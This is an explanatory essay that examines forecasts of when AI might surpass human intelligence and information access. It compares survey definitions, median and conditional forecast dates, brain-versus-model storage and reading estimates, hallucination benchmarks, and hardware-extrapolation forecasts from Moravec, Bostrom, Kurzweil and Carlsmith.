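# When AI Might Surpass Human Intelligence and Access to Information: The Forecasts and the 2050 Date

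## What the forecasts date, and who has said 2050

Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence, and a recurring answer is about 2050. The claim is that machines will around then exceed people both in general intelligence, the capacity to deal with more or less any problem a person can, and in the information they can reach and use. Some arguments link the two. In *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives machines' access to more data and memory as one reason to be confident that people can build AIs smarter than themselves.

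Much of the debate about dates now concerns language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. They read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Developers train a model rather than programming its abilities line by line. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky likens training to a massive amount of trial and error: the model makes a guess, the right answer follows, and a small adjustment to the model's internal settings makes a good guess more likely next time.

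### What counts as surpassing people

Forecasters have attached dates to at least half a dozen different events, and some of those events could lie decades apart.

The lowest bar in the forecasts is matching an ordinary worker. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to practise "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term to avoid older ones that might put respondents off. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and the two philosophers later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most existing professions or the professions in which most people work.

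The large researcher surveys that began in 2016 kept the name high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but defined it much more strictly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 round, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition now covers every task instead of "most professions", and it adds the requirement that machines be cheaper. Respondents had to set aside work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

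Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a related question, about the full automation of labour. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, this looks like nearly the same event as HLMI.

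Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest of the terms. It usually means AI at or above human level across most cognitive work, and each forecaster has to fill in the rest. The most exact recent version comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and practised forecasters whose predictions the Forecasting Research Institute collects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that passes two tests:

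- In every primarily non-physical occupation it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The panel members forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. The first milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the automated coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. A much later one is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make this testable, the group imagines placing the system in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The system qualifies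 if it could then fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States.

Superintelligence is a higher threshold than any of these. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The AI Futures Project defines "greatly" as a gap between the machine and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Bengio is confident that people can build machines smarter than themselves, but thinks it far from certain that they can build wildly smarter ones. Müller and Bostrom asked experts to suppose that machines had matched typical workers, then estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening within two years and 75% within thirty.

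The same machine can meet some of these definitions and fail others. An AI might prove famous theorems, draft contracts and read scans better than any specialist, but be unable to crawl under a sink and replace a pipe. It would not be HLMI, because replacing a pipe is a task, and it would not amount to full automation of labour, because plumbing is an occupation. It could still be AGI in LEAP's sense, which excludes physical trades, and it could be a top-expert-dominating AI or even a superintelligence, since those definitions concern cognitive work. Under the 2012 wording, the answer depends on the meaning of "most", which is unexplained. An AI that could only prove theorems would meet none of the definitions.

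AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected machines to be able to wire a new house before they could match top mathematicians. They put the wiring 17 years away, proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal 22 years away, and solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away.

### How to read a forecast date

A careful forecast gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Plotted over time, these probabilities form a curve that never falls. The median is the year when the curve reaches 50%. Forecasters usually show the spread by also giving the years when it reaches 10% and 90%.

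Suppose Ana gives AI a 10% chance of surpassing human intelligence by 2045, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2055, while Ben gives it 10% by 2029, 50% by 2050 and 90% only by 2120. A newspaper could report "2050" for both. But a government deciding whether to prepare before 2030 would get opposite advice from them, because Ana thinks it practically impossible by then and Ben thinks there is about a one in ten chance.

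Real curves tend to be lopsided like Ben's, because the event cannot happen in the past but can be delayed almost without limit. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10% point for the automated coder in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90% point in 2085. His 10% point is five years before the median, while his 90% point is more than fifty years after it. This lopsidedness is why forecasters prefer the median to the average. In the 2012–13 survey, respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and Müller and Bostrom report a median of 2040 for the 50% point and an average of 2081.

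A group's "median forecast" can mean two things. Müller and Bostrom took each person's 50% year and reported the middle one. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%.

Then there are conditions. Carla, a third invented forecaster, thinks there is a 60% chance that the event happens before 2100 and says that, if it does, 2050 is the median. Her 2050 is a conditional forecast. To get the unconditional one, multiply:

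chance by 2050 = chance before 2100 × chance by 2050 if it happens before 2100 = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Carla in fact thinks it more likely than not that 2050 will come and go without the event.

LEAP's 2050 date is conditional. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057 if the probability rises at a steady rate between those years. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but the usual summary, "experts expect AGI by 2050", still overstates what the panel said.

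Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that scientific work continues without major negative disruption, and so did Grace and colleagues in their HLMI question. The HLMI dates therefore do not account for a possible world war or collapse of research funding. Grace and colleagues did not give this instruction with their question on full automation.

### Where the date occurs

Seven sources account for much of the mid-century date's standing:

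- **2008.** The roboticist Hans Moravec, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), compared computer speeds with the brain and expected robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040 and superior ones "well before 2050".
- **2009.** Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI and concluded that many informed people thought human-level AI likely around the middle of the century, or plausibly sooner.
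- **2012–13.** Müller and Bostrom summed up their respondents' even-odds date for machines that match typical workers as 2040 to 2050.
- **2017.** The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2050, as Axios reported from an interview in the Guardian.
- **2020.** The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train "transformative AI", with a median of 2050 in the AI Futures Project's summary and about 2055 in Karnofsky's.
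- **2023.** Grace and colleagues obtained a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 from researchers who had published at leading AI venues.
- **2026.** LEAP's experts gave the conditional median of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

Schmidhuber's statement is the plainest of the seven and the least firm. His opinion carried weight because he helped to develop the neural networks behind speech recognition, but the reported prediction came with no probability or calculation. He also gave different timeframes in 2017. In June, in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he expected AI comparable to human intelligence "within the next few decades, no one can say exactly when", and superhuman AI very soon after. According to the summary above a December interview with him, The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be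 very interested in us* (2017), machines smarter than humans would emerge within two decades, or by about 2037. These statements do not contradict one another, since 2037 falls before 2050, but they suggest that 2050 was a rounded outer limit rather than a best guess.

Sometimes someone other than the forecaster chose the year. In the subheading of Moravec's article, robot brains only start to rival human intelligence by 2050, a later and weaker claim than the one he makes in the text. In October 2000 Carnegie Mellon University held a conference on whether computers would help or hinder a good world in 2050, a year the organisers had chosen. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), most of the speakers expected machines to reach or surpass human reasoning by then. Among the speakers, the inventor Ray Kurzweil named 2030 instead, and the roboticist Raj Reddy doubted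 that society would spend the billions needed to build robots that exceed people.

These seven methods date different events. Agreement on a decade would be impressive if seven independent methods had all dated the same event. Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect, not by a fixed level of ability. It must change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she took to mean roughly a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. When she released the model, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its numbers as "very much in flux".

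Some of these forecasts disagree even though their dates are close. LEAP's AGI is an easier target than HLMI because it excludes physical work, allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person, and exempts one task in ten. If the panel and the surveyed researchers held the same view of AI progress, the panel's date should be clearly earlier. Instead, the panel's 2050 is three years later than the researchers' 2047, and the gap grows to about ten years when the condition is removed. Part of the gap may be the extra time a product needs to reach the market and convince half a panel, but it is hard to read the two dates as estimates of the same thing. Moravec differs in the other direction, giving an earlier date for a harder event, since he expected robots to outperform people in physical work too.

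The timing of the questions also matters. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when people are asked. The median forecasts in the 2023 survey and from LEAP in 2026 were both 24 years ahead. The earlier forecasts were for somewhat further ahead, so this tendency cannot explain the whole list, but it could lead anyone answering in the mid-2020s to give a date near 2050.

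The list leaves out forecasts that do not fit 2050, so the agreement among those it includes is a result of how they were chosen. Respondents to the same 2023 survey put full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after HLMI, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the two answers differ so much. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2033 in February 2026, under a separate definition with four conditions.

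All seven forecasts are about intelligence or its effects, and none gives a year for the other half of the claim, when machines can access more information than people can.

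## When machines pass people in access to information

"Access to information" can mean at least four things: how much a person or machine stores, how much it has read, how fast it finds the right item, and how reliably it uses that item. A machine can be far ahead of people on one and behind on another, so each needs its own comparison.

### Storage

Estimates of what a human brain holds run from about a hundred megabytes to a million gigabytes.

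The low figure comes from Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who published it in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a faint memory could raise the score. Landauer often had scores from people who had never seen the material, and he subtracted these to remove what an intelligent person could guess. He then divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent memorising.

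The answer was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and eight bits make a byte.) Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Among his other methods, Landauer used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and estimated that storing each word took 30 to 50 bits (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019, *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*). All his methods gave a total of about a billion bits.

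The high figures come from counting synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to one another. Experience changes the strength of a synapse, so each one can hold some information. To find out how much, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, examined a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. They looked for places where the same nerve fibre touched the same receiving branch twice. Two such synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size is noise. The paired synapses differed by only about 8%, while synapses overall varied in size by a factor of 60. That range allows about 26 distinguishable sizes, so the size of one synapse can store about 4.7 bits.

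Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* put the resulting capacity of the whole brain at around a quadrillion bytes, which is a million gigabytes. The article's own count of 100 trillion synapses gives much less:

100 trillion synapses × 4.7 bits = 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes (59,000 gigabytes)

To reach a quadrillion bytes the brain would need about 1.7 quadrillion synapses, more than the top of the range that Merkle gives.

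Even 59 terabytes is nearly half a million times Landauer's figure. Most of the gap arises because the two methods measure different things. Landauer measured what people could show they had retained, and he left out skills such as riding a bicycle. A synapse count gives the number of states the synapses could be in. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity*, only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could easily reach that limit, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of its cells. *Artificial Stupidity* points out that synapses are also not fully independent, so adding up their separate capacities counts some information twice. A brain may also never fill its capacity. The memory researcher Paul Reber told Scientific American that people store things more slowly than they experience them.

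Whether a language model holds more information than a person depends on which estimate one uses. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. The largest model in the Chinese Qwen3 family has 235 billion parameters, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). At two bytes each, a common format, they take up 470 gigabytes. That is nearly 4,000 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits but less than 1% of the 59-terabyte estimate.

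A computer can also store information outside the model. Large hard drives hold 20 terabytes or more, so three of them match the 59 terabytes and fifty match Scientific American's quadrillion bytes. Only an early estimate of 10^20 bits, by the mathematician John von Neumann, would still be hard to match. He counted every impulse a brain conducts in a lifetime, which measures the signals a brain carries rather than the information it stores, and Merkle thought the number almost certainly too high. Machines have passed people in storage, and by Landauer's estimate they did so decades ago.

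### Reading

Suppose someone reads 250 words a minute, two hours a day, for 60 years:

250 × 120 minutes × 365 days × 60 years ≈ 660 million words

*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) makes a similar estimate by a different method. Its hypothetical reader reads two books a week from age 8 to 78. That makes 7,280 books, or about 660 million words if a book averages 90,000. The most extreme case it found was the British prime minister William Gladstone, who claimed to have read 22,000 books, which would be about two billion words.

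Developers trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages and dialects. At three quarters of a word per token, this is about 27 trillion words, or about 40,000 times what someone reading two hours a day would read in a lifetime and more than 13,000 times what Gladstone read in his.

The ratio somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. The corpus includes computer code, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes using earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code. Much of that repackages what the earlier models had already learned. But even if half the corpus were of this kind, the other half would still take 20,000 lifetimes to read.

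The model also cannot retain most of its training text word for word, though it may retain some passages. At about six bytes per word, the corpus would fill roughly 160 terabytes, about 340 times the size of the largest Qwen3 model.

The sum also leaves out nearly everything people have seen, heard and touched since birth, and nobody has a good way to convert a year of that experience into an equivalent number of books. Counting all the raw sensory data would probably overstate the information people take in, since little of it affects what they do. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) summarises a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people handle task-relevant information at around 10 bits per second, whether typing, moving, perceiving or remembering.

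A larger omission is how much people learn from little text. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information an adult English speaker has learned about the language itself. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms and about 300 bits for the meaning of each, which makes 12 million bits. Speech sounds, word pronunciations, word frequencies and grammar add only about half a million more. The total is about 1.5 megabytes, learned at nearly 2,000 bits a day over 18 years. By the reading estimate above, a person who starts at eight has read about 110 million words by eighteen, in addition to the speech they have heard. Qwen3's corpus is nearly 250,000 times larger. It also covers law, chemistry and more than a hundred other languages, so the two are not directly comparable, but people clearly need far less text to become fluent.

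Machines have passed people in how much they read, by a margin that no adjustment is likely to close, but not in how much they learn from each page.

### Finding the right item

A model can give facts it has not stored. In retrieval, the model writes a search query and ordinary software runs it on the web or a collection of files. The software then adds the results to the model's context, the text the model can draw on while it writes. The model answers from that text or searches again. This is how a model that finished training in the spring can report on an election held in the autumn.

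The context is limited to 128,000 tokens in the larger Qwen3 models, which is about 96,000 words, or roughly one book. A person reading at 250 words a minute would need more than six hours to read that much, while a model can process it in minutes or less. Long jobs exceed the limit, and the usual remedy was to have the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. OpenAI says that each summary could lose details, such as why an attempted fix had failed. Its GPT-6 Astra model can instead keep notes when it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and search its earlier contexts for anything the notes missed.

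Search works badly for anyone who does not know what to look for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an announcement from a firm that tests AI models, gives the example of a question about "MCP". In context, this clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, but a model that has never learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

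People have the same trouble. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* notes that experts with PhDs get 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field get only 34%, even with web access. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

Machines have passed people in how fast they find public text, and they can run many searches at once. They do not have access to more of it, because a person with a browser can open any public page that a model's search tool can open.

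### Using it reliably

Access to a fact is of limited use if the answer is wrong half the time with no warning. Artificial Analysis built the AA-Omniscience test to measure this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI system generated the questions from authoritative publications, and they were meant to be answerable only by experts in the field. Models take the test without web access or other tools, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

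*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a sample question about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Another sample question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. An AI grader counts 24.8 as correct, 25 as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect, and it treats "I'm not certain" as declining to answer.

Two of the resulting scores matter here:

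hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is thus the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all the questions it did not get right.

In the November 2025 results, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 got 39 right and about 49 wrong, for a net score near −10. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but declined to answer more often and had the highest score, 4.8.

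Accuracy then rose quickly. GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis' earlier standings with 57%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67% in later ones. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which left 3,000 and lowered most models' scores, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right on this harder version. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

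The tendency to guess has not fallen correspondingly. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. By the same calculation, Claude 4.1 Opus guessed wrongly on about half of the questions it missed in the original test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of only 4%.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, though, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question. In Artificial Analysis' current standings, the next best after Google's models is LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

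Humanity's Last Exam is a harder test, with 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it, the best model scored 8%. Artificial Analysis now also runs a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. In November 2026 the firm ranked Fable 5.2 first on it and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

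Work with real documents is harder still. GDP.pdf, a test from the company Surge AI, uses 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages and requires models to combine evidence from text, tables, charts and footnotes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, fully succeeded on 33.2% of the tasks. An answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion the experts wrote for it. A model that met each of ten criteria 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about 35% of such tasks.

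These results have no matching human score, so it is hard to say who is ahead. No single person is an expert in 42 fields, so a model with 79% accuracy on AA-Omniscience almost certainly recalls more than any individual would. But a lawyer who invented answers to half of the questions they could not answer would lose most of their clients, and the results don't show whether the model is better than a careful professional at recognising its own ignorance or at getting every detail right in a long file.

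### What machines still cannot reach

Passwords and laws protect most medical notes, company accounts and private messages, so a machine needs permission to read them, however well it searches. A hospital clerk with a login can see records that the most capable model cannot.

Other knowledge has never been written down. A cyclist cannot explain how they keep their balance in enough detail for a reader to do it, and an experienced mechanic may recognise a fault from a sound that no manual describes. Machines could capture some of this with cameras and sensors, but not by reading more text.

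Other facts are unavailable because nobody has observed them. A machine can derive new theorems from known ones, but it cannot look up whether an untested drug damages the liver. Someone first has to give the drug to a patient, an animal or at least a dish of cells, and wait for the result.

### Blanchard's argument for 2050

One forecaster, Niklas Blanchard, connects access to information with the mid-century date. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, the publication Return asked six AI experts, including Blanchard, for the year with a 50% chance of AGI, defined as a machine that matches or exceeds most humans in every learning, reasoning or intellectual domain. Blanchard answered "around 2050".

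He argues that machines already beat people at set tasks when someone has selected and organised the data. The next step is for machines to find unorganised data on their own and learn from it fast enough to cope with something new. A great deal of this "dark data" already exists, and sensors in clothes, buildings and the natural environment will produce more. Companies and governments will therefore need systems that learn how to learn.

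Machines have already partly passed people in access to information. Models search the web without a person choosing the pages. The Qwen developers used one model to extract text from a huge number of PDF-like documents and another to clean it up, which gave them trillions of extra tokens. People planned that project but did not organise the data by hand.

Models are less advanced at learning from what they read. When a model reads a page through a search tool, its parameters normally don't change, so it retains nothing of the page once the page leaves the context. Notes like those GPT-6 Astra keeps are a way around this, but they give the model a record to reread rather than a new skill.

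Blanchard's argument gives no basis for the 2050 date. Blanchard doesn't say how fast machines are improving, what level they have to reach or how long reaching it will take. Demand from companies and governments is a reason to expect investment, but it would fit 2035 or 2080 just as well. Much dark data is also unavailable because someone owns it, and better algorithms would not give machines access to it. Blanchard expects people to give up their privacy mostly voluntarily, which is a prediction about consent and law more than about machine learning.

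Access to information therefore gives little support to the 2050 date. Bengio's premise that AIs will have more data and memory than people is already true, because machines store more, read more and find public text faster. They have not clearly passed people in using information reliably. Access to private records, unwritten skills and unobserved facts depends on permission, sensors and experiments, and no forecast here gives a date for that access.

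## Dates from comparing computer speed with the brain

To calculate a date for machine intelligence, a forecaster needs something to measure and extrapolate, and the earliest choice was computer speed. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, measures how fast computing is getting cheaper, and finds the year when an affordable machine catches up. Then comes an allowance for writing the software:

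year = starting year + (doublings needed × years per doubling) + software delay

A thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024, and a millionfold gap takes about twenty.

### Moravec's retina

Nobody can count the brain's operations directly, so Hans Moravec began with a piece of nervous tissue whose work he thought he could reproduce. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It reports edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

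1 million patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion, or 10^14, instructions per second.

Moravec used chess to check his brain estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run about 3 trillion instructions per second to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If his brain estimate had been a hundred times higher, he could have called one three-thousandth plausible instead, so the check adds little support for the estimate.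 In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he calls the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

Moravec's estimate of the computer speed needed to match the brain had already risen a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and got 10^12. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years, but no such programme came. In an early essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he predicted human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. His date barely changed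 between the last two estimates because the price of computing had begun to fall faster. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 machine to be fast enough by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected a $1,000 machine to be fast enough by about 2030.

Moravec cared about price because supercomputers in 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power. He saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for much less. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

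Moravec's later dates of 2040 and 2050 come from his article in Scientific American, first published in December 1999. A later version is dated 2008. He says that a typical PC was a million times too slow and would take 30 or 40 years to catch up "at the present pace". But he also says that speed was doubling every year, which would close the gap in 20 years. The estimate of 30 or 40 years fits the slower rates of earlier decades. *Robots Among Us*, another version of the article, gives 20 or 30 years.

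Thirty or forty years from 1999 puts the hardware's arrival between 2029 and 2039. Moravec expected robots with human intellect by 2040, so he left almost no time for developing the software afterward. He was confident that robots would have overtaken people by 2050, but that was a round date and did not come from the calculation.

Moravec allowed so little time because he concluded that slow hardware had held software back and that software would keep pace as hardware improved. From 1960 to 1990 computer power in general grew 100,000-fold, but shrinking budgets kept AI programs on machines running about a million instructions per second, which he equated with an insect's brain. When AI researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, their programs could soon read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

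### Bostrom's and Kurzweil's versions

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10^14 as a low estimate and counted signals between neurons for a high one:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He wrote this as 10^17 operations per second, although his dates fit the unrounded figure. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to use such machines.

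Bostrom's "wild guess" for software was that neuroscientists might need about fifteen years, until 2012, to learn enough of the brain's basic principles for programmers to copy them. He did not add the fifteen years to the hardware date because this work would go on while the hardware improved. He also doubted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, could predict much beyond 2012, so the later end of his hardware range depends on extending the trend past the point where he trusted it. His paper set out a case for superintelligence by about 2033, but in 2008 he added that he gave it less than a 50% chance by then.

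Ray Kurzweil took the trend furthest. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that technological progress is exponential because each generation of technology helps people build the next, and that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001, so the growth rate was itself increasing.

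Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He forecast that $1,000 would buy a machine that fast by about 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains by about 2049. The 2023 date assumes hardware specialised for neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. He estimated that this brings the date forward by about six years.

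Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, which is technological change so rapid that it ruptures human history. Neither is among the dates he listed in 2001 for when brain-equivalent computing power would fall to a given price. Human-level AI in 2029 would come six years after the date he gave for $1,000 buying the computing power of a human brain, which leaves little time to develop the software. The singularity is a different event from human-level AI, so anyone who cites 2045 as his date for machines matching people is off by sixteen years.

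### How much the brain estimate matters

A thousandfold disagreement about the brain moves the date less than one might expect. Multiplying the estimate by ten adds 3.3 doublings, whatever the starting figure. Take Moravec's 1999 PC, which at a millionth of his brain estimate ran 10^8 instructions per second, and treat it as costing $1,000. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, a $1,000 machine reaches 10^14 in 2029 and 10^17 in 2044:

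| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 10^15 | 2022 | 2034 | 2046 |
| 10^16 | 2026 | 2039 | 2052 |
| 10^17 | 2029 | 2044 | 2059 |

Each factor of ten in the brain estimate adds about three years, five years or nearly seven, depending on the column. The price trend matters more. If the doubling time is two years instead of one, the date is 20 years later for the lowest brain estimate and 30 years later for the highest. A forecaster who chooses a slow trend and a fairly high brain estimate can therefore arrive at 2050 from hardware alone.

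Joseph Carlsmith wrote the most thorough review of the brain figure, consulting more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gave most weight to counting signals, as Bostrom had. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thought a neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Bostrom's figure is just above the top of this range, largely because he assumed 100 signals a second, at least a hundred times Carlsmith's rate.

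Another problem Carlsmith found is that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It can also anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, and adapt to different light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, so the retina alone might need as much computation as Moravec allotted to the whole brain. Scaling these networks up to the whole brain gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 operations per second. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight because the networks may use many more operations than are needed to do what the retina does.

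He used physics to estimate a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 standard operations per second. The limit is not strict, because the brain may not work through operations of that kind, but most of his other estimates were far below it.

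Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed below 10%. The minimum could be lower than the amount he judged to be enough. He compares the brain to an old bridge, which can show a builder how many bricks would be enough for a new one but not the fewest needed. He also warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

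### The software objection

A computer as fast as the brain still needs a program to run. Kurzweil wrote that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", but critics thought he had badly underestimated how hard the software would be to write. The best-known criticism is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes Allen and Greaves's view that human-level software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought scientists had barely begun to understand the brain and would have to speed up enormously to finish by 2045. They expected research to slow down instead because of a "complexity brake", which means that progress gets harder as the subject becomes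 more complicated.

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves also rejected the law of accelerating returns as a basis for prediction, writing that such laws "will work until they don't" (extracted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

Kurzweil answered Allen within days. According to *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he thought Allen had not read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book he had written partly to rebut the complaint that software was "stuck in the mud". He compared technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the gas as a whole is highly predictable. Similarly, he argued, individual projects are unpredictable, but the price of computing follows a smooth curve. For example, when vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, engineers moved on to another technology.

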